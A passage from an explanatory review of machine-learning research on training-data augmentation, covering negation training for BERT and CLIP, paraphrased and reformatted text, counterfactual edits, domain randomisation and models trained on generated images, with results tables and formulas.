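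Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 20,000 examples of each kind and tested it on the negated LAMA sentences, none of which it had trained on. The model makes an error when its first choice is the word that "not" rules out.

| Source of the facts | BERT right on original sentences | BERT's errors on negated sentences | Errors after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 13.5% | 8.6% | 2.1% |
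| ConceptNet | 15.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx | 29.1% | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| Google-RE | 10.2% | 3.8% | 1.1% |

Accuracy on the original sentences hardly changed. The error rates in the third column look low mainly because BERT got most of the original sentences wrong to begin with. On T-REx it gave the right answer to 29.1% of the original sentences and repeated such an answer in 21.4% of the negated ones, so adding "not" removed only about a quarter of these answers. After the training it removed about 60%, and in the other 40% or so the model still gave the answer that the sentence rules out.

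The model must have learned something more general about "not" than to avoid repeating a word from the sentence before. That rule could have been enough in training, but the test sentences had no sentence before them. Some of the gain on SQuAD and ConceptNet came from something else, because training only on the examples without "not" cut the errors on those two sets almost in half. Hosseini and colleagues don't explain why. The same training did nothing for T-REx or Google-RE.

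The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using three standard datasets, and tested it on pairs that contain negation. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.5% on RTE, the smallest dataset, but only from 44.2% to 46.0% on SNLI and from 60.6% to 60.9% on MNLI. They suspect the long fine-tuning on the two large datasets made the model forget what it had learned about negation. Mixing some of the negation training back in did not help.

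The model with extra training also made new mistakes. For example, one text stated that the Beatles and the Doors had used Moog's synthesiser. Ordinary BERT correctly rejected the claim that the Beatles had not used Moog's instruments, but the model with extra training accepted it.

MohammadHossein Rezaei and Eduardo Blanco avoided both the penalty and hand-written labels in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025). In one of their two training tasks, the model reads a sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. A program can find the answer in any text, so the training data takes little work to produce. BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same type, improved on nine tests that involve negation. On CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negated statements, the gains ranged from 1.8% to 9.1%. Gains of this size suggest that the task helps but is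 far from solving the problem.

All these experiments used models that are very small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about what blank-filling teaches than about how today's largest models respond to "not".

### Captions that mention what is missing

Models that connect images and text have a similar difficulty, probably because people write captions about what a picture shows. Few would caption a photograph of a beach "no elephants", so a model trained on captions has few examples of absence to learn from, and it can usually match a caption to a picture by looking for the things the caption mentions.

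In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues tested models on 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. One task was to find pictures that contain one thing but not another. The other was to choose the correct caption from several, some of which contained negations. Many of the models did no better than guessing.

They then fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, on millions of synthetic captions that include negations. This raised the share of correct pictures the models found for negated searches by up to 10%, and their accuracy at choosing captions by up to 28%. Choosing captions is closer to a multiple-choice exam, so the larger gain may overstate how well the models would handle a freely typed search.

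Synthetic captions of this kind are also easy to get wrong. A street scene may contain a bicycle that its caption doesn't mention. If a program then adds "with no bicycle" to the caption, it teaches the model something false, so the program has to check the picture as well as the text.

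## Does rewriting text make its content easier to use?

Filling in blanks trains a model to supply a fact from different clues. Rewriting does something similar by stating the fact in several wordings, orders or formats. On invented biographies, rewriting can let a model use facts that it would otherwise store but be unable to use. The gains on real text are smaller, and some probably come from cleaner writing and more training on questions.

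Other edits change the right answer, for instance by turning a negative film review into a positive one. Training on these edited examples makes classifiers much better at handling similar edits, but for some tasks ordinary new examples are just as useful.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. They trained small language models from scratch on short biographies of all these people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of them. They tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half, who had appeared in training only through their biographies.

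In the simplest dataset, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. In others, a program chose new wordings from about 50 templates for each sentence, shuffled the sentences, or did both. Here is one person's biography from the simplest dataset and from one of the varied ones.

| Sentence | Single biography | A varied version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | Anya Briar Forger originated from Princeton, NJ. |
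| 2 | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | She dedicated her studies to Communications. |
| 3 | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | She gained work experience in Menlo Park, CA. |
| 4 | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | She developed her career at Meta Platforms. |
| 5 | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | She came into this world on October 2, 1996. |
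| 6 | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | She pursued advanced coursework at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. |

Both versions contain the same six facts, but the training text made a very large difference to the test results.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
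| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had learned its training text well enough to predict the first token of each fact in a biography with over 99% accuracy. Increasing the model's size and training it for up to 1,350 passes over the data did not help it answer questions.

Shuffling each biography once made the result worse, probably because of the birth date. In the standard order, the birth date always comes right after the name, and the model answered 33% of questions about it correctly, which accounts for more than half of the 9.7% average. After one shuffle, any given fact, including the birth date, comes right after the name for only about a sixth of the people. Each person still has only one text, so the model never sees any person's fact in more than one position.

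Mixing questions into the original training also worked. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half the people, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, and the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. They compare this to a pupil who studies past exam papers before the textbook. The method took many questions, about four for every biography in the training mix.

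### Which words lead to the fact

A model trained on only one biography per person can learn to produce "Meta Platforms" from everything before it, such as the birth date, university and degree, but a question gives the model only the person's name.

To check whether this was the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model and fed it a biography one token at a time. At chosen points, they used a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each fact from the model's internal state. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe identified all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

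A second probe gave the model only the person's name. Across the datasets, the probe's accuracy correlated closely with the model's accuracy on questions. Varied text had therefore taught the model to link each fact to the name, and fine-tuning could then use that link. This is good evidence for the original proposal because it shows a change in what the model stores as well as a better score.

The benefit also extended to people whose biographies had not been varied. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the people with one biography each rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect, so the varied text apparently has to resemble the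 text it is meant to help with.

This is much better transfer than Zhou and colleagues found from common to rare image classes. The biographies may be an easier case because they all give the same six kinds of fact in similar sentences.

BERT-like models did not benefit from varied biographies in the same way. They did well on birth dates and degree subjects but badly on the other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to clues inside the answer. If the program hides "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the model can learn to restore it from "WA" without linking it to the person born there.

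That seems to conflict with the good results of masked fine-tuning, but BERT-style training hides so few words that "WA" usually stays visible when "Bellevue" is hidden. Masked fine-tuning often hides both, and the model then has to use the name.

### New formats and scrambled words

Paraphrasing can introduce errors, and some text, such as a poem, must keep its wording. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed only the format. Their program puts a document in quotation marks, brackets or asterisks, adds spaces or a pound sign at the start, or inserts extra spaces between words.

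They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that leaves the text alone. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small. This method also requires the loss to stay small when the weights move a little in the worst direction:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε), for all shifts ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ sets the size of the shift. (A small weight-decay term completes the loss.) It is a form of regularisation, like the strong weight decay that explained much of the apparent benefit of masking.

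Zhu and colleagues further trained Qwen 2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had either one biography or three paraphrases, and every version of the model trained for the same number of steps. The table shows the share of questions the model answered exactly right before any fine-tuning on questions.

| Training | One biography | Three paraphrases |
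|---|---|---|
| Text unchanged | 7.1% | 24.9% |
| Format changes | 24.3% | 54.9% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Both | 43.2% | 74.9% |

Format changes to one biography, such as extra spaces and asterisks, helped almost as much as paraphrases did. This casts doubt on the idea that a model has to see a fact in different words. Sharpness-aware minimisation did nearly as well without changing the text, so rewriting may help partly by acting as regularisation.

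Randomly inserting, deleting and swapping words had the opposite effect. When Zhu and colleagues tested a standard method that does this, the score fell from 7.1% to 0.0%, below the 0.7% the model scored before training on any biographies. Swapping two words can attach a fact to the wrong sentence, and deleting one can remove half of an employer's name.

Randomly replacing tokens was the best single method in Chen and colleagues' comparison of ways to corrupt training text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) also found that it reduces overfitting. After 32 passes over 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, a 134-million-parameter model had a loss of 6.42 on new text with replacement and 7.80 without. The lowest loss during training differed much less, at 4.84 with replacement and 4.97 without.

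These results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues' model still had to predict the original words. When a program edits the document itself, the model learns to predict the wrong words. The tests also measure different abilities, since a model can get better at predicting ordinary text without learning who worked where.

Paraphrases helped much less once Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on questions about half the people. With unchanged text, Qwen 2 then scored 52.8% after training on one biography per person and 54.5% after training on three paraphrases per person. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 89.6% and 94.2%. These gains are much smaller than the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% in the other experiment, but the two experiments are not closely matched. Both of these models had already trained on huge amounts of web text, much of it about people, which may have had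 the same effect as the celebrities' biographies. They also had only 1,000 people to learn.

Gains were also modest on more realistic text. Format changes and sharpness-aware minimisation together added at most 7.3 points on articles about films from 2023.

### Teaching a model a small library

A company might want a model to know the company's documents, which state most facts only once. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn from such documents, using 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens in total). They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 further, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the texts.

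Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse. Training on repeated paraphrases helped, but each extra batch added less, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens. They argue that knowing a subject well takes more than reading restatements. A student of linear algebra, for example, also reads lecture notes, worked applications and answers to other people's questions.

Their alternative, EntiGraph, first asks GPT-4 to list the people, places and concepts in a document. It then gives GPT-4 the document and two or three of these at a time, and asks it to write about how they are related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much text as the original.

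| Llama 3 8B | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.49% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
| No further training, with relevant passages to read | 60.35% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, with relevant passages to read | 62.60% |

Guessing would score 25%. Training on EntiGraph text raised the model's score about 80% as much as letting it read relevant passages did. Doing both gave the highest score, but if a developer can look up the documents when a question arrives, the training adds only about two points.

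GPT-4 may have passed on some of what it already knew about these books, but most of the useful information must have come from the documents. When GPT-4 answered without the texts, it scored only 51.30%, less than the much smaller Llama 3 scored after training.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple theory, in which a document is a set of links between things. If the text links A to B and B to C, a model trained on it learns those two links but not the one from A to C. A program then picks two things at random and, if a chain of links connects them, writes out what follows from that chain, which the model then memorises.

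Suppose there are V things, so there are V(V − 1) possible ordered pairs, and k of those pairs would lead the program to write out a particular missing link. The chance that the model has learned the link after t rounds is

1 − (1 − k / (V(V − 1)))ᵗ

Ten things make 90 ordered pairs. After 90 rounds, the model has a 63% chance of having learned a link that only one pair produces, and a 99% chance of having learned one that five pairs produce. The model tends to learn the easy links first, so each extra batch of text helps less. Accuracy eventually levels off because the program can only write out what follows from the document. A formula of this type fits the measured accuracy closely, but a curve that rises steadily and then slows is fairly easy to fit.

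In this theory, GPT-4 works out the connections, and training on the rewritten text lets the smaller model store more of them without making it reason better. The result is useful, but the varied text does not force the smaller model to find the content itself, which was the proposal's aim.

Later work tests whether a model can rewrite text for its own training. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, combines EntiGraph with a method in which a model generates extra pretraining text from a fixed collection, without help from an existing instruction-trained model. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model improved by 16.6% after training on 840 million tokens of its own paraphrases. But the model has to paraphrase well enough. In the paper's own tests, text from a one-billion-parameter Llama model was of little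 use.

### Rephrasing the web

Developers also rephrase ordinary web pages at very large scale. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common methods, which turn a page into either clear prose like Wikipedia's or questions and answers. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project rephrased two trillion tokens, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Hugging Face.

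Niklaus and colleagues compared different kinds of rewriting under the same conditions. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Half of the text came from the higher-quality part of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and the other half was text from the same source that a small Gemma model had rewritten.

| Rewritten half | Average score on 12 tests |
|---|---|
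| None (all original FineWeb text) | 11.82 |
| Prose in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |

They conclude that most earlier ways of rephrasing offer negligible benefit over well-chosen web text, based on a comparison with DCLM, a different web collection, which scored 13.77. But the rewritten text came from FineWeb, and even the plain paraphrase scored 1.3 points higher than unaltered FineWeb text. Rephrasing therefore helped, though less than choosing a better source did.

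The advantage of tables and questions is harder to interpret. In a more detailed comparison, training on tables raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM, which alone adds about 1.6 points to an average of twelve tests. The same model scored 7.66 on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings, against 9.25 for DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that looks like the test. The biographies raise a similar doubt, since mixing questions into training also helped there.

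Variety in the rewritten text mattered more than how closely the rewriter followed instructions. Qwen 3 followed the instructions for writing word problems every time in a sample of 1,000, while SmolLM2, a model of the same size, wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still did better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". A rewriter this repetitive replaces the surface patterns of web text with its own.

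Rewriting with a larger model mostly did not help. Training on word problems from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters gave a score of 14.76, slightly lower than with the one-billion version. This appears to contradict the megadocs experiments, where the small Llama model failed, but Niklaus and colleagues used different instructions and much more web text. Size did help with the most complicated instructions they tried. Training on rewritten text alone was worse than mixing it with original pages, especially for tutorials, which scored 12.32 alone and 14.30 in the mix.

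Niklaus and colleagues used these findings to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. Its best version scored 17.18, which is 3.4 points above DCLM.

Companies report gains of a similar size. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that models trained on its rephrased text beat those trained on Nemotron's by 3.1 points at one billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. The method is part of the system that prepared seven trillion tokens for Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B model. DatologyAI sells this kind of work, so its choice of comparisons deserves some caution. When Niklaus and colleagues tried two of the company's methods, continuing and summarising a page, neither beat DCLM.

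*From Data to Device* (2026) presents ELMOD, a German-first model for phones. For its training data, Qwen3-8B rewrote 83.9 billion tokens of pages with low educational value into 73.3 billion tokens of textbooks, children's textbooks and blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on better original pages.

These projects mostly test whether rewritten text is better training material overall. Unlike the experiments with biographies, they do not isolate the effect of training on several wordings of the same fact. A rewriter that removes repetition and filler from a page would improve the result even if it stated every fact only once.

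### Edits that change the answer

All the rewriting methods so far change a text's wording while aiming to keep its content fixed. To create counterfactually augmented data, people instead edit a text just enough to make a different label correct.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Both versions are about a sports film, so a classifier cannot use the subject to tell them apart.

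Having workers edit reviews to turn good ones into bad ones, and vice versa, removes misleading clues without anyone having to list them. Simple classifiers trained on ordinary reviews had learned that "horror" suggests a bad review and "romantic" a good one. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so the words appeared equally often in good and bad reviews once the edited copies were included. Randomly recolouring the ground under cows and camels also removes a misleading clue, but someone first has to notice that the ground is misleading.

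The fairest comparison is between two training sets of equal size, one with 3,400 ordinary reviews and the other with 1,700 reviews and an edited version of each. The support vector machine in the table is a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word.

| Model and training | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, ordinary reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
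| Support vector machine, edited pairs | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| BERT, ordinary reviews | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT, edited pairs | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Training on the pairs lowered each model's accuracy on ordinary film reviews by less than two points and raised it on edited reviews and Amazon product reviews. Results on Yelp and Twitter were similar. BERT gained much less than the simpler model on edited reviews, probably because it had already learned in pretraining that the word "horror" does not make a review negative.

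### Why the gains often disappear

Results were worse for natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on either 8,300 examples that included Kaushik and colleagues' edits or 8,300 ordinary ones, then tested it on MNLI, which has more varied sources of text. Training on the set with edits gave no advantage over training on the ordinary set, though it was better than training on the 1,700 unedited originals alone.

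The edited set also had less varied language, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. This is expected when people are asked to change as little as possible.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. If a picture caption says that a woman and her two children are eating pizza, then "The two children are eating" is true, and an editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Since only the verb differs between the two versions, a model can learn to rely only on verbs, and may then miss the mistake in "The three children are eating". The number is also a useful clue, but because the editor didn't change it, training treats it like an irrelevant one.

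They show how this can happen in a linear model with two groups of useful clues and one misleading clue. Let the combined strength of the useful clues be 1, and let s be the part that belongs to the clues people edited. Under the paper's assumptions about how the clues vary, training with edits gives a larger error than ordinary training if

s < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

So in this model, the method is sure to help only if editors cover more than about three-quarters of the useful information.

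Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples.

| Training examples | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind and lowered it on the others, much as training on one kind of image noise failed to help with another. When Joshi and He used more kinds of edit without adding examples, accuracy on MNLI rose. Training on one kind did not always hurt the others, however. On a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every kind of edit they tested.

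Editors' habits can also create shortcuts. Editors often made a sentence false by adding "no" or "not", which strengthened an existing link between those words and contradiction. Joshi and He found that models trained on the edits did worse on sentences that contain a negation but don't contradict anything. On one test, they got 49.6% right, compared with 57.5% after ordinary training. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness.

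Language models can now write the edits much more cheaply, but the results are still mixed. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies opinions about particular features of a product or service. Training on edits that passed a validity check raised accuracy on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, while edits from a simple prompt raised it only to 68.7%. Accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 87.2% to 88.4%.

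*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested edits in several languages. The edits generally made models more robust on SIB200, a topic classification test, but less robust in English on XNLI, a multilingual inference test. The method may work better for sentiment and topic because a few words often determine the answer, and an editor is likely to change those words. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on any word in either.

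## Can generated images replace real ones, and what happens when models train on model output?

Generated images come from two kinds of source. A program can draw a scene from instructions, so its developer chooses every shape, colour and light and knows the correct label. A generative model such as Stable Diffusion learns from about two billion real captioned pictures, then makes new ones to match a text prompt. The developer chooses the prompt and a few settings, and the model determines the rest of the image.

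Images made by a program can replace real ones in narrow tasks where a developer can list nearly everything that varies. Images made by a generative model can train good general-purpose networks, but real images from the generative model's own training data have usually worked better. Errors can build up when each new model trains on the output of the last one, mainly if that output replaces real data.

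### Unrealistic scenes for a real robot

Domain randomisation applies the original proposal to a whole simulated scene. The developer randomises everything that shouldn't affect the answer, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks entirely on simulated pictures to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. The simulator gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checkerboard pattern, moved the camera and the lights, and put up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. Colour did not indicate which object to look for, so the networks had to use shape and size.

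Let x be the facts that determine the answer y, such as the object's shape and position. Let e be everything else in the scene, and o(x, e) the resulting picture. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes the loss as an average over both, which in the notation used earlier is

D(θ) = E_x E_e [ ℓ( f(o(x, e); θ), y ) ]

Training on generated images works like training with the augmented loss, except that the program produces the examples as well as the alterations, so the developer needs no real images.

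Each of the eight trained networks located one simple shape. Their average error was about 1.5 cm in real photographs and 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulated images. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Randomisation helped mostly with what the developers had thought to vary. When Tobin and colleagues left irrelevant objects out of training, the average error was 1.5 cm for an object alone but 7.2 cm when other objects were nearby. The full method reduced the error in cluttered scenes to 1.8 cm. Results also got much worse with fewer than 1,000 different textures.

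Tobin and colleagues limited the randomness in the simulator by fixing the table's height and keeping the simulated camera within a few centimetres of the real camera's approximate position. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually start by building a simulator that is close to the real equipment, so that random variations around it cover what the robot will encounter.

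### One drawing of each traffic sign

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, went further and trained a network on a single clean drawing of each of 43 German traffic signs. It got 95.9% of real photographs right, compared with 98.8% for people. The photographs came from the same collection whose negatives the 2017 networks had failed to recognize.

Their program rotates and distorts a drawing of a sign and pastes it onto a background, which is often the previous training picture. Anything the network has just learned to associate with the old sign is then in the background of a picture with a different label, so relying on it raises the loss. The program also changes each pixel slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's loss. This prepares the network for differences that the program cannot draw, such as a branch in front of the sign.

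| Training on one drawing per class | Real traffic signs | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Distortions and random backgrounds | 72.0% | 81.9% |
| With worst-case pixel changes | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| With earlier pictures as backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% |
| With both | 95.9% | 90.2% |

The method suits traffic signs because they are flat, rigid and made to a standard design. Any camera view of a flat object is approximately a perspective distortion of the original drawing, which eight numbers can describe, so a program can produce practically every possible view of a sign. Handwritten digits are harder to cover this way, and dogs would be harder still. People write a 4 in ways that tilting or stretching a printed 4 would not produce. Accuracy on digits levelled off at about 90%, while people get 98%.

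Listing the distortions gave only 72.0% on its own, though, and the treatment of backgrounds and pixels added the other 24 points. The backgrounds did not have to be realistic. Another team's network scored only 79.2% after training on 100,000 synthetic signs in front of real trees, roads and sky.

Jin and Rinard also trained a network on the real photographs, and it got 98% of the real test pictures right. But they could reduce its accuracy to zero by searching for the most misleading background for each drawing, without changing the sign. The network had learned from the real photographs to rely on the surroundings, which their own training method was designed to prevent.

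Rendered signs have since become more realistic. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) contains 105,500 pictures of 211 German signs. A network trained on real photographs recognised 89.4% of the signs in one version of the dataset, compared with 77.1% in CATERED, another synthetic collection. This tests how closely the pictures resemble photographs, but the success of the plain drawings suggests that resemblance isn't the only thing that matters in training.

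### Six hundred million generated pictures

A generator trained on photographs can supply the variety found in pictures of dogs, kitchens and birthday parties, even though nobody can list everything that varies in them.

*Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2023) introduced SynCLR, a method that trains a vision network on generated images. Llama 2, a language model, wrote 150 million captions based on class names from standard image datasets. Stable Diffusion then made four images for each caption, 600 million in total. The network learned to give similar features to images that share a caption and different features to the rest.

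Let a be the features of one picture and b₁, …, b_K those of the pictures it is compared with. If P is the set of pictures that share its caption, the main part of the loss is

− (1/|P|) Σ_{i in P} log [ exp(a·bᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(a·bⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a small constant. The loss falls when a is closer to the pictures in P than to the others. Anything that the caption leaves open, such as the lighting or the dog's pose, can differ between the four pictures, so the network learns to ignore it. The generator in effect performs the augmentation.

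The researchers tested the features by freezing the network and training a simple classifier on top of it. The table compares networks of roughly equal size. CLIP was trained on 400 million real captioned pictures, and DINO v2 on 142 million selected real pictures with help from a larger network.

| Accuracy | SynCLR | CLIP | DINO v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.7% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Average of nine other datasets | 89.0% | 85.7% | 89.0% |
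| Aircraft models (one of the nine) | 81.7% | 59.5% | 79.4% |
| German traffic signs | 78.6% | 86.6% | 72.8% |

SynCLR avoided real data only in the network's main training, though Tian and colleagues describe it as learning without any real data. The final classifier learned from real labelled photographs, and so did Stable Diffusion. SynCLR was also weaker than CLIP on traffic signs, which were not on the list of subjects for its captions.

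Results were slightly worse when the language model had to pair objects with random places, such as a blue whale with a football field, than with plausible backgrounds. Tian and colleagues suspect that such captions are too unlike the ones Stable Diffusion was trained on. Strange combinations did no harm in the robot's simulator. A simulator can draw an unusual scene as accurately as an ordinary one, but an image generator is less reliable on scenes that were rare in its training data.

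### How far more pictures help

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, set a harder task. They trained classifiers directly on generated pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with no final training on real ones. Between 125,000 and 4 million pictures, the loss L on real photographs followed a power law,

L ∝ (1/D)^k

where D is the number of training pictures and k measures how quickly more of them help. If k were 0.2, ten times as many pictures would cut the loss by 37%. On ImageNet as a whole, k was larger for real photographs than for generated ones, although it was smaller for some classes. Above 4 million pictures the gains slowed, which Fan and colleagues attribute partly to the size of the network.

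Accuracy depended heavily on the generator's settings. Stable Diffusion's guidance setting controls how strictly a picture follows its prompt, and a high value produces clear but similar pictures. With 1.3 million pictures and only the class name as a prompt, lowering the guidance from 7.5 to 2 raised accuracy from 31.2% to 47.8%. Adding captions to the prompts raised it to 55.0%, but those captions described real ImageNet photographs, so part of the gain came from real data.

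Models trained on generated pictures did better on some tests that are unlike ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on new photographs, on a set of artworks and other renditions, and on sketches. The standard phrases in the last two rows are 80 prompt templates written for CLIP.

| Training pictures | New photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million real photographs | 66.7% | 40.3% | 29.4% |
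| 1 million generated from captions | 45.3% | 35.7% | 19.5% |
| 1 million generated from standard phrases | 40.4% | 52.9% | 33.5% |
| 64 million generated from standard phrases | 49.6% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can be especially useful when the test pictures differ a lot from the training data. The second row suggests a narrower conclusion, because the same generator did worse than real photographs on all three tests when its prompts described photographs. The standard phrases describe sketches, cartoons and sculptures as well as photographs, so those networks were trained on pictures similar to the test pictures. Mintun and colleagues found the same pattern with corruptions. Synthetic data is still useful in such cases, since typing "sketch" is much easier than collecting sketches of 1,000 kinds of object.

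Some classes hardly improved no matter how many images the researchers added, because Stable Diffusion could not generate them correctly. k was higher for classes whose generated images a good classifier could recognise, but it was almost unrelated to how varied the images were.

Combining real and generated images helped most when data was scarce. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on captions paired with a real image, a generated one, or both. With a million captions, average accuracy on 15 datasets was 9.9% with real images and 16.5% with both. With 371 million captions, it was 65.7% with real images, 66.1% with both, and 48.8% with generated images alone. The combined sets had two images for every caption, so some of the gain at the small scale may come from having more images.

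### Real pictures from the same source

SynCLR's large lead over CLIP on aircraft may reflect the choice of training images rather than anything the generator added to the photographs it learned from. Tian and colleagues deliberately generated many aircraft pictures, whereas CLIP was trained on a general collection. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They searched LAION-2B, Stable Diffusion's own training data, for real pictures of their target subjects, and fine-tuned a CLIP model on either those or generated ones.

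| Fine-tuning of CLIP | Accuracy on aircraft models |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated pictures | 68.7% |
| 139,000 real pictures from LAION-2B | 82.7% |

About 15,000 real pictures were as useful as 500,000 generated ones. On all five datasets in the study, real pictures matched or beat an equal number of generated ones. Adding generated pictures to the full set of real aircraft pictures made the model worse.

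A theorem called the data processing inequality explains why this is not surprising. Let W be some fact about the world, D the real data, and G pictures that a generator makes using only what it learned from D. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

Generating pictures from data cannot add information about aircraft that the data did not contain. The theorem doesn't prove that real pictures always train better networks, because the same information can be easier or harder to learn from. Prompts can also add information from elsewhere, such as a language model's information about where tigers live. But the theorem does show that when generated pictures help a developer who has few photographs, the benefit comes from some of what the generator learned from two billion others. With the traffic signs, the information came from the official drawings and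 from the programmer's knowledge of how a flat object can look.

Geng and colleagues then tested why generated pictures train worse models than real ones. They added noise to real aircraft pictures and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which keeps most of the content but adds the generator's typical flaws. Even a little noise lowered the trained model's accuracy, so these flaws cause part of the gap. But pictures altered fairly heavily in this way still trained a better model than fully generated ones, so errors of content must matter too. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, and Stable Diffusion often drew the engines or wheels wrongly.

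Searching the generator's training data only works if the developer has access to it, and most companies keep that data private. It also fails if the data contains little of what the developer needs. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adapted Stable Diffusion with real medical images, and the images it then generated trained a better classifier than medical images from LAION did. The extra information came from the real images used to adapt the model.

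### Prettier pictures, worse training data

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 and found that the gap between real and generated training images had widened with newer generators. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and tested on real photographs scored 73.0% when the training pictures were real, 45.5% when they came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and only 9.9% when they came from Qwen-Image (2025). The network trained on Qwen-Image pictures scored 97.9% on test pictures from the same generator, so it had learned its training material very well.

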